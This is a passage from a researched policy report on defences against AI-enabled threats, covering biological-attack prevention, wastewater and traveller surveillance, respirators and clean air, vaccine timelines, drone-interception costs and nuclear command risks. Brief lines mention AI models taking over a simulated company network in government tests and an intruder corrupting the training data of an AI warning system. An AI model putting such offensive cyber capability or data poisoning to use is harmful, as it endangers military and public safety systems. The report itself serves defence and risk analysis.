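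The defence in the second row is already weak. A survey of 57 of the most advanced biological AI tools, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open source. The developers of Evo 2, a genomic model, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers retrained it on such data and recovered a modest ability to work with one of those viruses.

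Restricting tools and data also hinders scientists who use them to develop medicines. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore favour tiered access, with most data open to everyone and only a small, high-risk part limited to vetted users. Guerra makes a similar proposal, which would slow some legitimate research, especially at institutions with few staff to handle applications.

Several imperfect measures can be effective together. If three measures each independently stopped half of all attackers, only one attacker in eight would get past all three. But the measures often fail against the same attacker. An employee of a respected laboratory might pass the customer check, have approved access to the restricted tools and use the equipment without raising suspicion. Chan and colleagues identify such insiders as a distinct risk for this reason. Laboratories need their own controls, such as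 requiring a second person to approve sensitive work.

The separate RAND report that Axios describes sets out nine strategies for managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) likewise arrange measures by the steps an attacker would have to take. They found that researchers had done much to evaluate the risks of AI in biology but much less to develop practical measures against them.

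### Can resilience deter a biological attack?

In the Belfer Center's report, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make these measures part of a wider strategy they call deterrence by resilience. They argue that threats of retaliation work poorly against biological attacks, because investigators may need a long time to identify the attacker, and a terrorist group may not care about retaliation. A country can instead discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed, spread or bring any advantage.

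The strategy has six parts: prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and long-term resilience. Prevention covers the checks on AI, DNA and laboratories. Attribution means finding out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national library of the traces that genetic engineering leaves, and AI tools that recognise them, to help with this. The other parts include monitoring for new diseases, protective equipment and vaccines, which limit an outbreak after it has begun.

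The paper presents this as an alternative to deterrence by denial, but the difference is small. It defines denial to include stopping an adversary from achieving its objectives, and an attack that causes little harm has usually failed to achieve them. The framework does add a reason to count public health spending as defence spending, even in years without an outbreak.

Deterrence of this kind depends on what the attacker wants. A government that hopes to weaken an enemy's army gains little if the army has good masks and vaccines, and it risks infecting its own population. Someone who wants publicity may be satisfied with a small outbreak and a lot of fear. Defences also deter only attackers who know about them and believe they work. A beginner who trusts an AI model's overconfident advice might try anyway. Good defences would still save lives in that case, as they would in a natural pandemic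 or a laboratory accident.

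## How can a country limit an outbreak that prevention missed?

A country can limit an outbreak by detecting it early, protecting the workers who keep essential services running, and cleaning indoor air. Vaccines and treatments also help, but they would probably arrive too late to stop the first wave of a fast-spreading disease.

The most useful early measures are pathogen-agnostic, meaning they work against many disease agents, including unknown ones. A good air filter, for example, removes particles carrying smallpox, influenza or a new virus, whereas a smallpox vaccine does not protect against influenza. Such measures matter more if AI helps attackers alter a pathogen to evade existing tests and vaccines.

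Such measures are worth having even if no attack comes. By one estimate, common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or roughly $2,000 per worker. If cleaner air prevented a tenth of that loss, it would save about $30 billion a year.

### "Delay, Detect, Defend"

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first set out this strategy in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). "Delay" means keeping dangerous genetic sequences and synthetic DNA from attackers while a country builds its other defences. "Detect" means sequencing the genetic material in sewage and air to find any agent that is spreading. "Defend" means physically preventing infection.

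Esvelt first considers the few attackers who want mass death for its own sake. He doubts that medicine can stop them, because they could choose an agent that resists known drugs and vaccines, and a virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute doses. Covid-19's omicron variant infected a quarter of people in the United States and perhaps half of those in Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced.

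Esvelt's goal is therefore to keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going even in a pandemic that kills 90% of the people it infects. The same preparations would help in a milder one. He also co-founded SecureBio, a non-profit that now helps run one of the main US detection networks. Much of the evidence on detection comes from SecureBio and its partners.

### How an unknown agent stands out

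Most disease monitoring uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects a stretch of genetic material that scientists have chosen in advance. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it can miss an agent that nobody expected. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of a new mpox strain that began spreading in an outbreak in September 2023. Scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared in August 2024.

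Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. For wastewater, it works as follows:

1. Staff collect sewage from a treatment plant, or toilet waste from arriving aircraft.
2. A laboratory concentrates the viruses and extracts their genetic material.
3. A machine reads up to a billion or more short fragments, known as reads.
4. Software compares the reads with known genomes and searches for suspicious patterns.

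An unknown agent can stand out in the last step because it resembles a known pathogen, because it joins pieces of genetic material that do not occur together in nature, or because it is growing exponentially. If an infection doubles every four days, a fragment of the agent's genetic material might appear in 10 reads one week, then 34, 113 and 381 over the next three weeks. A common gut bacterium might appear in far more reads, but the number would stay fairly steady.

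Growth is the most important clue for a truly new virus that shows no signs of engineering, but the operating networks seem to depend more on detecting known pathogens and engineered sequences. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes automated alerts for the former and a search for the latter. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open peer review, similarly asked that a study of wastewater in Missouri describe its method as "broad but reference-guided rather than fully untargeted".

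### Why sensitivity costs money

Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a review of these methods, cites a study in which fewer than 0.6% of sequenced fragments came from viruses, even after the researchers removed solids and bacterial cells. Most of the viruses detected in sewage by sequencing infect bacteria or plants. A laboratory therefore has to sequence a very large number of fragments to find a few from a rare human virus.

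In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sewage data from four studies with estimates of local infections to calculate what share of sequencing reads would come from the Covid-19 virus if 1% of people caught it in a week. The share ranged from about 4 to about 2,400 reads per 10 billion, depending on the study. A sample of one billion reads would therefore contain about 240 from the virus in the best case and probably none in the worst. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of this gap.

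The table shows their estimates of the yearly cost of monitoring one site, assuming that detection takes 100 reads from the virus. The ranges reflect the differences between studies.

| Type of virus and method | Detection once 1% of people have had it | Detection once 0.01% have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like Covid-19, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
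| Like Covid-19, enriched | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, 0.01% is 100 people and 1% is 10,000. If infections double every four days, the outbreak takes about 27 days to grow from 100 people to 10,000, so a city that pays only for the less sensitive system gets its warning almost four weeks later.

Enrichment makes detection much cheaper by using probes that pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses, in this case about 40 respiratory ones. But it may make the test less sensitive to anything else, which is a serious drawback against an attacker who can find out which viruses the probes target. Esvelt therefore recommends using targeted tests mainly to map the spread of an agent that untargeted sequencing or doctors have already found.

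### What is a 14-day head start worth?

If infections grow exponentially, acting earlier reduces the number of infections at the time of the response by a factor of

**2^(days gained ÷ doubling time)**

If infections double every 4 days, a country that acts 14 days earlier will face about one-eleventh as many infections when it acts (2^3.5 ≈ 11.3). For example, it would face about 1,000 infections instead of 11,300. Health workers may still be able to trace most of the contacts in an outbreak that small.

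The calculation assumes that infections double at a constant rate throughout the 14 days and that officials act as soon as they receive the warning. If the laboratory and the officials take seven of those days, the factor falls from 11 to 3.4. The factor also depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads. With the full 14 days, it would be 128 if infections doubled every 2 days, but only 3.4 if they doubled every 8.

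Starting the response when there are one-eleventh as many infections may not reduce total deaths by the same factor. If the response only slows the outbreak, many of the same people may catch the disease later, although hospitals would have more time to prepare.

### What operating programmes found in 2025 and 2026

SecureBio and its partners run CASPER, a US network that sequences wastewater without choosing targets in advance. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people. The results followed the trends in PCR tests and patient data for Covid-19, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections. According to PREreview, the Missouri study's Covid-19 counts agreed only moderately with PCR over 78 weekly samples,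 but the study also detected H5N1 bird flu in spring 2024 without specifically targeting it.

CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing* reports that CASPER appeared to detect one person infected with measles in the Chicago area. The sewer system serves over a million people, according to SecureBio (2026). By March 2026, the network had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio says it does not yet know how many cases CASPER missed, so these detections cannot show how reliable the method is.

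Speed is the network's main weakness. Its fastest time from collecting a sample to warning a local health partner was seven days, and most samples took longer. SecureBio thinks the network could cut this to five days, and eventually to three with much more money.

Testing wastewater for a known virus sometimes gives earlier warning than doctors do. In New Mexico in 2025, it detected measles at least five days before any confirmed case in the same county, according to CIDRAP's *Look to the sewers*. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* reports that Wisconsin officials detected measles in sewage in February 2026 but learned of a confirmed patient later the same day.

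Testing at airports can help detect diseases arriving from abroad earlier. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects nasal samples from volunteers on international flights and wastewater from aircraft, according to its *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data* (2025). More than a million people have taken part, and the programme has analysed over 2,600 aircraft samples (TravelPulse, *CDC Biosurveillance Program Surpasses One Million Air Travelers*).

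In June 2025, the programme found a highly mutated Covid-19 variant, BA.3.2, in a traveller from the Netherlands. The first US detection in a patient became known more than six months later, in January 2026. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* reports that by 11 February the variant had been found in wastewater samples from 25 states but in samples from only five patients. This is good evidence that monitoring travellers and sewage can find a variant that clinics miss. It is weaker evidence about a new disease, because laboratories first test the pooled nasal samples by PCR for selected pathogens and sequence only the positive ones, according to *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026).

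### False alarms

A system that looks for anything unusual will often find something harmless. CASPER once flagged an engineered virus that came from vaccine research near one of its sites. It also found a mumps virus that did not match the strains circulating in the United States but did match a vaccine strain used abroad, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller.

The more fragments a laboratory tracks, the more alarms it will get. If it tracks a million fragments, and each week one in 100,000 appears by chance to grow exponentially, staff would have 10 false alarms to investigate every week. Requiring the same pattern at two independent sites would eliminate almost all of these false alarms, but it might delay real ones. Seasonal colds would still trigger alarms because they spread exponentially in many cities at once.

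AI already helps with this work. SecureBio gives frontier models the flagged reads, a search tool and written criteria, and the models handle the clear-cut cases. SecureBio says this has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%. It did not give an error rate, however, and the saving would be of little use if the models dismissed an important read.

Officials can also match their response to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm might justify a second sample and a new PCR test, while closing schools would need confirmed cases in patients. This protects public trust, but waiting for confirmation uses up part of the head start. According to the Brown Pandemic Center, scientists still do not know exactly how wastewater measurements relate to the number of infected people, which makes officials less willing to act on them. The uncertainty is much higher for emerging threats than for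 diseases that are already common, according to the National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024).

### Respirators, cleaner air and far-ultraviolet light

An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Measures that are too weak to achieve this alone can achieve it together. Suppose each person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 40% of those infections, respirators prevent 30% of the rest, and isolation prevents 30% of what remains, each person infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.9 others, provided that the measures' effects are independent.

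| Measure | How it works | Evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | Filter the air that the wearer breathes | Strong in laboratory tests, unclear in trials at work | On sale, but workers need stockpiles and practice |
| Ventilation and filtration | Replace or clean the air in a room | Well-understood physics, few trials that measure infections | On sale, but large upgrades are expensive and often noisy |
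| Far-ultraviolet light | Inactivates viruses in air and on surfaces | Strong in laboratory tests, little evidence on spread in buildings | Lamps on sale, but long-term safety is unsettled |

**Respirators.** A respirator seals against the face, unlike a surgical mask, which leaves gaps. Reusable ones have replaceable filters, so a country can store them for years and workers do not need a new one every shift. Esvelt prefers powered respirators, which use a battery-driven fan to push filtered air into the mask. He estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient could be exposed to up to 10,000 infectious units, and that a powered respirator in perfect condition would cut this to between one and six. A worker who touched the outside of the respirator while removing it could still become infected.

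Workplace trials have produced less clear results. ResPECT, a large US trial published in 2019, compared disposable N95 respirators with medical masks among health workers. About 8% of the respirator group and 7% of the mask group had confirmed influenza in a season, a difference that chance could explain. Participants wore their equipment only near patients and could catch influenza elsewhere, so the trial is weak evidence about a highly lethal pandemic in which people wear respirators all day. It does show that a good filter may not help much if people wear it for only part of the time they are exposed.

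Esvelt wants respirators to be comfortable and even stylish enough that people keep them on. He puts the number of US workers who provide food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing at roughly 34 million, or just over 10% of the population. Governments would need to know who these workers are and be able to deliver respirators to them within days. Crews who operate pumps and breakers by hand would need respirators as much as nurses would.

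The researcher Carl Shulman considers a more ambitious version, in which people live and work under the conditions of a maximum-security laboratory. He guesses that some rich countries could do this if they had years of warning and mobilised on the scale of the Second World War, but he doubts that governments would spend so much on a speculative risk. The expense is a strong objection to protecting everyone to that standard, but a much weaker one to providing respirators for one person in ten.

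**Ventilation and filtration.** If a classroom's air is replaced twice an hour, adding a portable filter that provides the equivalent of four more changes cuts the steady concentration of virus by about two-thirds, assuming the air mixes well. The advantage of cleaning air over masks, testing or isolation is that the children do not have to do anything. Esvelt notes that aircraft change their air more than 20 times an hour while their ventilation is running, and that reaching this level in ordinary buildings is expensive. Someone sitting next to an infected person can still breathe in the virus before the filter removes it.

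Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometres, might safely disinfect occupied rooms because it barely penetrates the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye. Conventional germicidal ultraviolet light can harm both, so building owners usually point it at the ceiling. According to Esvelt, each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre of far-ultraviolet light reduces infectious pathogens by about 90%.

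The benefit depends on how much light people can safely receive. In 2022, one international body's limit for this light was 23 millijoules per square centimetre a day, while a US body allowed 478 on skin. If the daily dose were spread over eight hours, light at the stricter limit would take about 20 to 40 minutes to achieve a 90% reduction, and light at the looser limit would take a minute or two. Protecting two people in conversation requires a much faster effect. Esvelt suggests 1 millijoule per second, which over eight hours would be 60 times even the looser skin limit.

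Early safety results for the lamps are encouraging. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of regular exposure, and a human volunteer's skin had only slight bronzing after a very large dose. But there have been few studies, and Esvelt calls for research on long-term eye exposure and on the effects on open wounds and skin microbes. The lamps can also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms that use them may need better ventilation.

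By 2022, no one had shown that the lamps reduce the spread of disease among people, either. Esvelt proposed installing them at many sites of one organisation, switching on a random half and testing the occupants for a year. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet appliances in shared areas of Australian care homes, published in 2025, found slightly fewer respiratory infections, but its main result could have been due to chance. Residents could still infect each other in their bedrooms, so installing lamps throughout a building might work better. That would be expensive with the lamps available in 2022, which Esvelt priced at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres.

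### Will people cooperate?

Unlike cleaner air, testing and isolation need a lot of cooperation from the public. Daily testing can control an outbreak only if it detects people before they are most contagious and most of them then stay at home. Contact tracing may also be too slow for influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it.

Esvelt suggests a phone app that warns users when an infection reaches a friend of a friend of a friend. People could then be more careful before the disease reached them, and places without cases would not need a lockdown. The app could be useful even if only a small share of people joined. However, false reports could frighten users, and people who cannot afford to miss work might ignore accurate warnings. Paid sick leave would probably help these people more than a better warning.

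### Can a vaccine arrive in 100 days?

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first Covid-19 vaccine authorised after a large trial took 326 days from publication of the virus's genome. The table shows where a country could save time.

| Step | What can shorten it | What still takes time |
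|---|---|---|
| Design | Prototype vaccines for related viruses | Very little, since design can take a day |
| First doses | Factories that are already running | Making sterile doses and checking them |
| Trials | Contracts and plans agreed in advance | Waiting for immune responses, side effects and enough infections |
| Mass production | Starting before the trials finish | Filling vials and testing each batch |
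| Delivery | Local factories and rehearsed distribution | Reaching people and waiting for immunity to develop |

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major US hospitals to keep permanent trial teams with contracts negotiated in advance, so that doctors could enrol patients without months of paperwork. They also propose a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on its arrangement with airlines. These proposals address the slow steps in the response, whereas funding faster vaccine design would save at most a day.

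AI is most useful before an outbreak, when it can predict the shapes of viral proteins and help scientists design prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. During an outbreak, it could save more time on treatments than on vaccines. In 2020 developers found some of the first Covid-19 antibodies in the blood of recovered patients. AI models can now propose proteins that might bind to a virus as soon as its genome is known, though developers still have to make those proteins and test them in people.

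Even 100 days is a long time in an outbreak. If infections doubled every 4 days without slowing, one infection would become about 33 million by day 100. If cleaner air, respirators and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 10 days, it would become about 1,000. A fast vaccine programme therefore depends on these physical defences, and a country with only one of the two may get little benefit from it.

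US government funding for rapid vaccines fell in 2025. In August the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a viral protein, so developers can adapt them quickly to a new virus. The department had already cancelled an award of more than $700 million to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines, including one against H5N1. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, agreed to provide up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's H5N1 vaccine, but this does not replace the wider US programme.

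Detection also depends on uncertain funding. SecureBio's work on CASPER relies mainly on the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and in March 2026 SecureBio was still raising money to get its results faster. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a federal trust fund for early warning that would last several years and release extra money automatically in an emergency. Without such a fund, a laboratory that found a new virus might have to raise money to sequence more samples while infections doubled every few days.

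## How exposed are armed forces and nuclear command to AI-enabled attack?

Armed forces are most exposed to cheap drones and to intrusions into the networks and companies they rely on. Nuclear forces are harder to reach, and nobody has publicly shown that AI could let an attacker take control of them. A more plausible danger is that a government launches nuclear weapons by mistake because it has false information or too little time to decide.

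Much of the evidence is secret, so the table grades each weakness on public evidence alone. A weakness is "demonstrated" if an enemy or an accident has exposed it in real operations, "exercised" if testers have exposed it in a trial, and "conjectured" if neither has happened.

| Exposure | Weakness | Evidence | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon software and military networks | One local flaw can open the way to linked systems | Exercised | Simulated attacks, strict limits on access |
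| Suppliers and civilian services | Forces cannot repair or move equipment without private companies | Demonstrated | Spare parts, in-house repair skills, other suppliers |
| Satellites and timing signals | An enemy can drown out or imitate weak signals | Demonstrated | Navigation and communications that work without satellites |
| Bases within reach of cheap drones | Many interceptors cost far more than the drones | Demonstrated | Cheap interceptors, dispersal, shelters |

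These weaknesses all predate today's AI models. AI would mainly let more attackers exploit them, though for the first three this is still largely conjecture.

### Weapon software and military networks

In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the cybersecurity of weapons under development. It found that testers routinely discovered flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. Officials in charge believed the weapons were secure and discounted some of the test results as unrealistic.

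The Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E) pays teams to attack military networks as a hostile state would. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers more than 70 cyber assessments in the year to September 2025, which again showed that links between systems magnify the risk from a local flaw. Nine of them tested the physical security of military sites, and at several sites the teams found weaknesses that would also have let an intruder into the networks. A system cut off from the internet can still be attacked. DOT&E reported that fairly simple attacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions during tests in fiscal 2023.

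AI could replace some of the skilled labour that such attacks need. OpenAI's newest models took over AISI's simulated company network in every run they completed, but nobody was defending it. Attackers would also find a weapon's software harder to obtain for study than ordinary business software. The test therefore does not show that the models could disable a warship, but it is a reason for armed forces to run similar trials on their own systems.

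One defence is a "zero trust" network, which is designed on the assumption that intruders are already inside, so it keeps checking each user and device. DOT&E concluded in fiscal 2022 that even partial use of this approach could help forces keep operating under attack if they had well-trained defenders. The checks can fail, for example when a ship loses contact with the server that confirms identities, so crews need a local fallback.

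During the exercise Global Thunder 2025, DOT&E saw US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, make measurable progress in combining data from sensors on several nuclear command networks. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command's main set of systems could keep working under cyberattack.

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, is now short of staff. In May 2025 the US defence secretary ordered it to shrink its workforce and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Some DOT&E staff also told GAO (2026) that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid certain tests. Buying weapons faster helps when an enemy changes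 its drones every few months, but this is a bad time to reduce testing because AI is making software flaws easier to find.

GAO has recommended involving testers when a weapon is first planned and testing it repeatedly during development. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. Early testing would help most with weapons because crews may be unable to install a patch until a ship or aircraft returns from deployment.

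### Suppliers and civilian services

Armed forces are also exposed to weaknesses in companies they do not control. DOT&E found that the F-22 fighter is "still not maintainable without contractor support", because Air Force mechanics rely on staff from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to diagnose hardware failures. The MH-139A helicopter, which the Air Force is buying to protect its nuclear missile bases, was often unavailable during tests because supply problems delayed repairs. An attack on a key supplier could cause similar delays across a whole fleet, although neither of these cases involved an attack.

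In 2014 a US Senate inquiry found that, in a single year, sophisticated attackers had broken about 20 times into contractors that move American troops and equipment. The military command that hired the contractors knew of only two of these intrusions. Armed forces also depend on civilian power, ports and telephone networks, where groups such as Volt Typhoon have gained access ahead of a possible war.

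In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a rule that requires contractors to show they meet set security standards before they win certain contracts. This should make some easy attacks harder, though small suppliers may struggle to afford compliance. Armed forces can also stock spare parts, train their own mechanics and rehearse a deployment without the port's computers. Arranging in-house repair later is expensive if the original contract did not give the government the manufacturer's technical data.

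### Satellites and timing signals

A GPS receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, about 20,000 km away. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. Military radios and data networks use the same signals to synchronise their clocks. The signals are so weak on arrival that a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to give a false position (spoofing). Neither technique needs AI, and both have been routine in the war in Ukraine.

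Attackers can also disrupt a satellite service through its equipment on the ground. Around the start of its invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia attacked Viasat's satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used. The attack disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe but did not affect the satellite.

The main backup for GPS is inertial navigation, which calculates position from the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but small errors accumulate. A system that drifts by a kilometre an hour is good enough for a ship whose crew can check its position against the coast, but may not be for a long-range missile. Many weapons therefore combine inertial navigation with GPS, as the US StormBreaker glide bomb does, according to DOT&E. DOT&E also oversees two Army navigation systems, one for soldiers on foot and one for vehicles,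 that are intended to keep working when GPS is unreliable.

Small atomic clocks can keep radios synchronised when the timing signal disappears. Forces can communicate through several satellite companies, cables, and high-frequency radio, which reaches beyond the horizon by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. High-frequency radio carries far less data than a satellite link, so a headquarters used to live video has to practise working with short text messages. In fiscal 2026 DOT&E planned to assess US Space Force systems that support nuclear command.

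### What does it cost to stop a cheap drone?

Iran answered the US and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 with thousands of Shahed-136 drones, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Each can carry a 40 kg warhead up to 2,000 km. Defenders stopped most of them, but Fox News reported that the strikes killed six US service members in Kuwait.

*Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by the US think tank CSIS, puts the price of a Shahed drone at $35,000, while other estimates range from $20,000 to $50,000. The Patriot air defence system fires PAC-3 missiles at the most dangerous targets. The United States has approved the sale of 500 of these missiles to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each, according to *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem* (Mukhina, 2026). Ukraine also makes small, far cheaper interceptor drones that chase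 and destroy Shaheds. A Ukrainian defence adviser put their average cost at up to $3,000 in *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

The price of one interceptor is only part of the cost, because some miss. Dilo's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026), from a Ukrainian business site, explains the full calculation:

**cost per interception = (all interceptors fired × price + share of radars, crews and training) ÷ drones stopped**

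Russia launched nearly 19,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the winter of 2025–26, according to figures from President Zelenskyy cited by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026). The table shows the cost of stopping them all, excluding radars, crews and training. The number of interceptors fired is an assumption, and a generous one for the Patriot.

| | Patriot PAC-3 | Interceptor drone |
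|---|---|---|
| Price of one interceptor | $4.2 million | $3,000 |
| Interceptors fired per drone stopped | 1 | 2 |
| Cost per drone stopped | $4.2 million | $6,000 |
| Compared with a $35,000 Shahed | 120 times as much | About one-sixth as much |
| Cost of stopping 19,000 drones | $79.8 billion | $114 million |

A rich country can afford to fire one $4.2 million Patriot missile at a $35,000 drone in a single raid, but it cannot afford to fire 200 a night in a long campaign. No country would use Patriots this way for a whole winter, and FPRI notes that Ukrainian crews bring down many Shaheds with machine guns on trucks.

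Defenders can run out of interceptor missiles before they run out of money. Lockheed Martin made about 600 PAC-3 missiles in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *$20,000 drones vs $4 million air-defense*. At last winter's rate of about 210 drones a day, and with one missile fired per drone, a year's production would last less than three days. UNIAN's *ПВО нового поколения* (2026) reports an FPRI estimate that US and Gulf crews fired 943 Patriot missiles in the first 96 hours of the Iran war, although some were aimed at ballistic missiles. The missiles Ukraine is buying will not arrive until after 2030. Ukrainian firms, by contrast, were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day by early 2026, according to Just Security.

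Expensive interceptors are still sometimes the right choice. If a drone is about to hit a $100 million aircraft and nothing else can stop it, a $4.2 million Patriot missile is worth firing. Patriots can also stop ballistic missiles, which are much too fast for interceptor drones. The strongest argument for cheap interceptors is that they save Patriots for use against ballistic missiles.

An attacker can accept heavy losses if its drones are cheap enough. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia often lost more than 75% of its drones. If 100 drones cost $3.5 million and 25 get through, each hit costs Russia $140,000. If the defender stops 90, each hit costs $350,000.

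Russia is now making its drones harder to stop. Dilo reports that Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds in October 2026 but only 66% of jet-powered ones, so the jets got through about three times as often. On the night before 10 November, jets made up 96 of the 162 drones launched. Faster interceptors cost more. One maker quotes under $10,000 each, so using two per jet would cost about $20,000 before radars and crews. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of stopping one jet-powered drone at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the method.

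AI could make jamming less useful against drones, because a drone that recognises its target with a camera can complete its attack without a radio link or GPS. A Ukrainian air force officer told a March 2026 event that Russia had fitted some Shahed drones with AI to get round electronic warfare, according to UNIAN. Fully autonomous swarms, in which hundreds of drones divide targets among themselves, remain conjecture in the public record.

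### Dispersal, shelters and new programmes

Some drones will get past any interceptor, so bases also have to limit the damage. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched small drones from lorries near Russian air bases and destroyed several bombers parked in the open, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Defences designed to detect aircraft hundreds of kilometres away did little to stop them.

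A concrete shelter protects an aircraft from fragments and near misses, so the attacker needs a direct hit on each one. The attacker also may not know which shelters are empty. Nets and light roofs cost less and can stop very small drones, though not a Shahed. Dispersal means spreading aircraft over more bases. One successful raid can damage all 24 aircraft at a single base, but if six stand at each of four bases, the attacker has to succeed four times to damage them all. However, every extra base needs fuel, mechanics, guards and its own drone defences.

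The first US purchases of cheap interceptors have been small. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the United States and its allies sought Ukraine's help after spending billions of dollars on missiles in three days. A US drone-defence task force ordered $5.2 million of interceptor drones in early 2026 (Warrior Maven), little more than the price of one Patriot missile. The US Army is also testing vehicle-mounted lasers, which cost very little per shot but work less well in fog and dust. On 30 October 2026 Ukraine opened grant competitions for cheaper air-to-air missiles and radars.

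### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. A decision to retaliate passes through four steps.

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars report a missile launch | False data create an attack or hide one | Separate types of sensor with separate software |
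| Assessment | Officers judge whether the report is real | Staff accept a wrong AI summary | Access to the original data, and training in doubting the summary |
| Decision | A leader decides how to respond | The leader has minutes and a persuasive recommendation | Human authority, and forces that can survive a first strike |
| Transmission | Crews receive and authenticate the order | An intruder or fault blocks the order, or someone forges one | Codes and several independent communication routes |

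Accidents have already caused several of these failures, but AI's part in them is still conjecture. The News (2026), summarising the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that AI in nuclear command is believed to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. SIPRI (2024) described technical and logistical obstacles that could slow its adoption.

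An intruder could try to make a nuclear warning system report a false attack, or corrupt the data used to train an AI warning system. False alarms have already happened by accident. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live US warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

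Separate sensors help because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a sensor never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while a real attack comes on one day in a million. About 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms are then false. If a second, independent sensor is equally accurate, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, so an alarm from both is about as likely to be real as false. That is much more reliable than one sensor, but still far too unreliable to justify a launch. This improvement disappears if one AI program interprets both sensors, because a single fault or intrusion could make them appear to agree.

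**Assessment.** AI can search far more data than officers can and might confirm an attack sooner. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, accepts that this could give leaders more time. It also warns that AI may be unreliable here because there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from and because officers may be unable to tell how a model reached its conclusion. Over time, staff may stop questioning the machine (automation bias). An officer who had seen the system be right 10,000 times would have been less likely to doubt it, as Petrov did.

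A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but neighbouring countries have far less time to decide how to respond. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to add AI to its own response.

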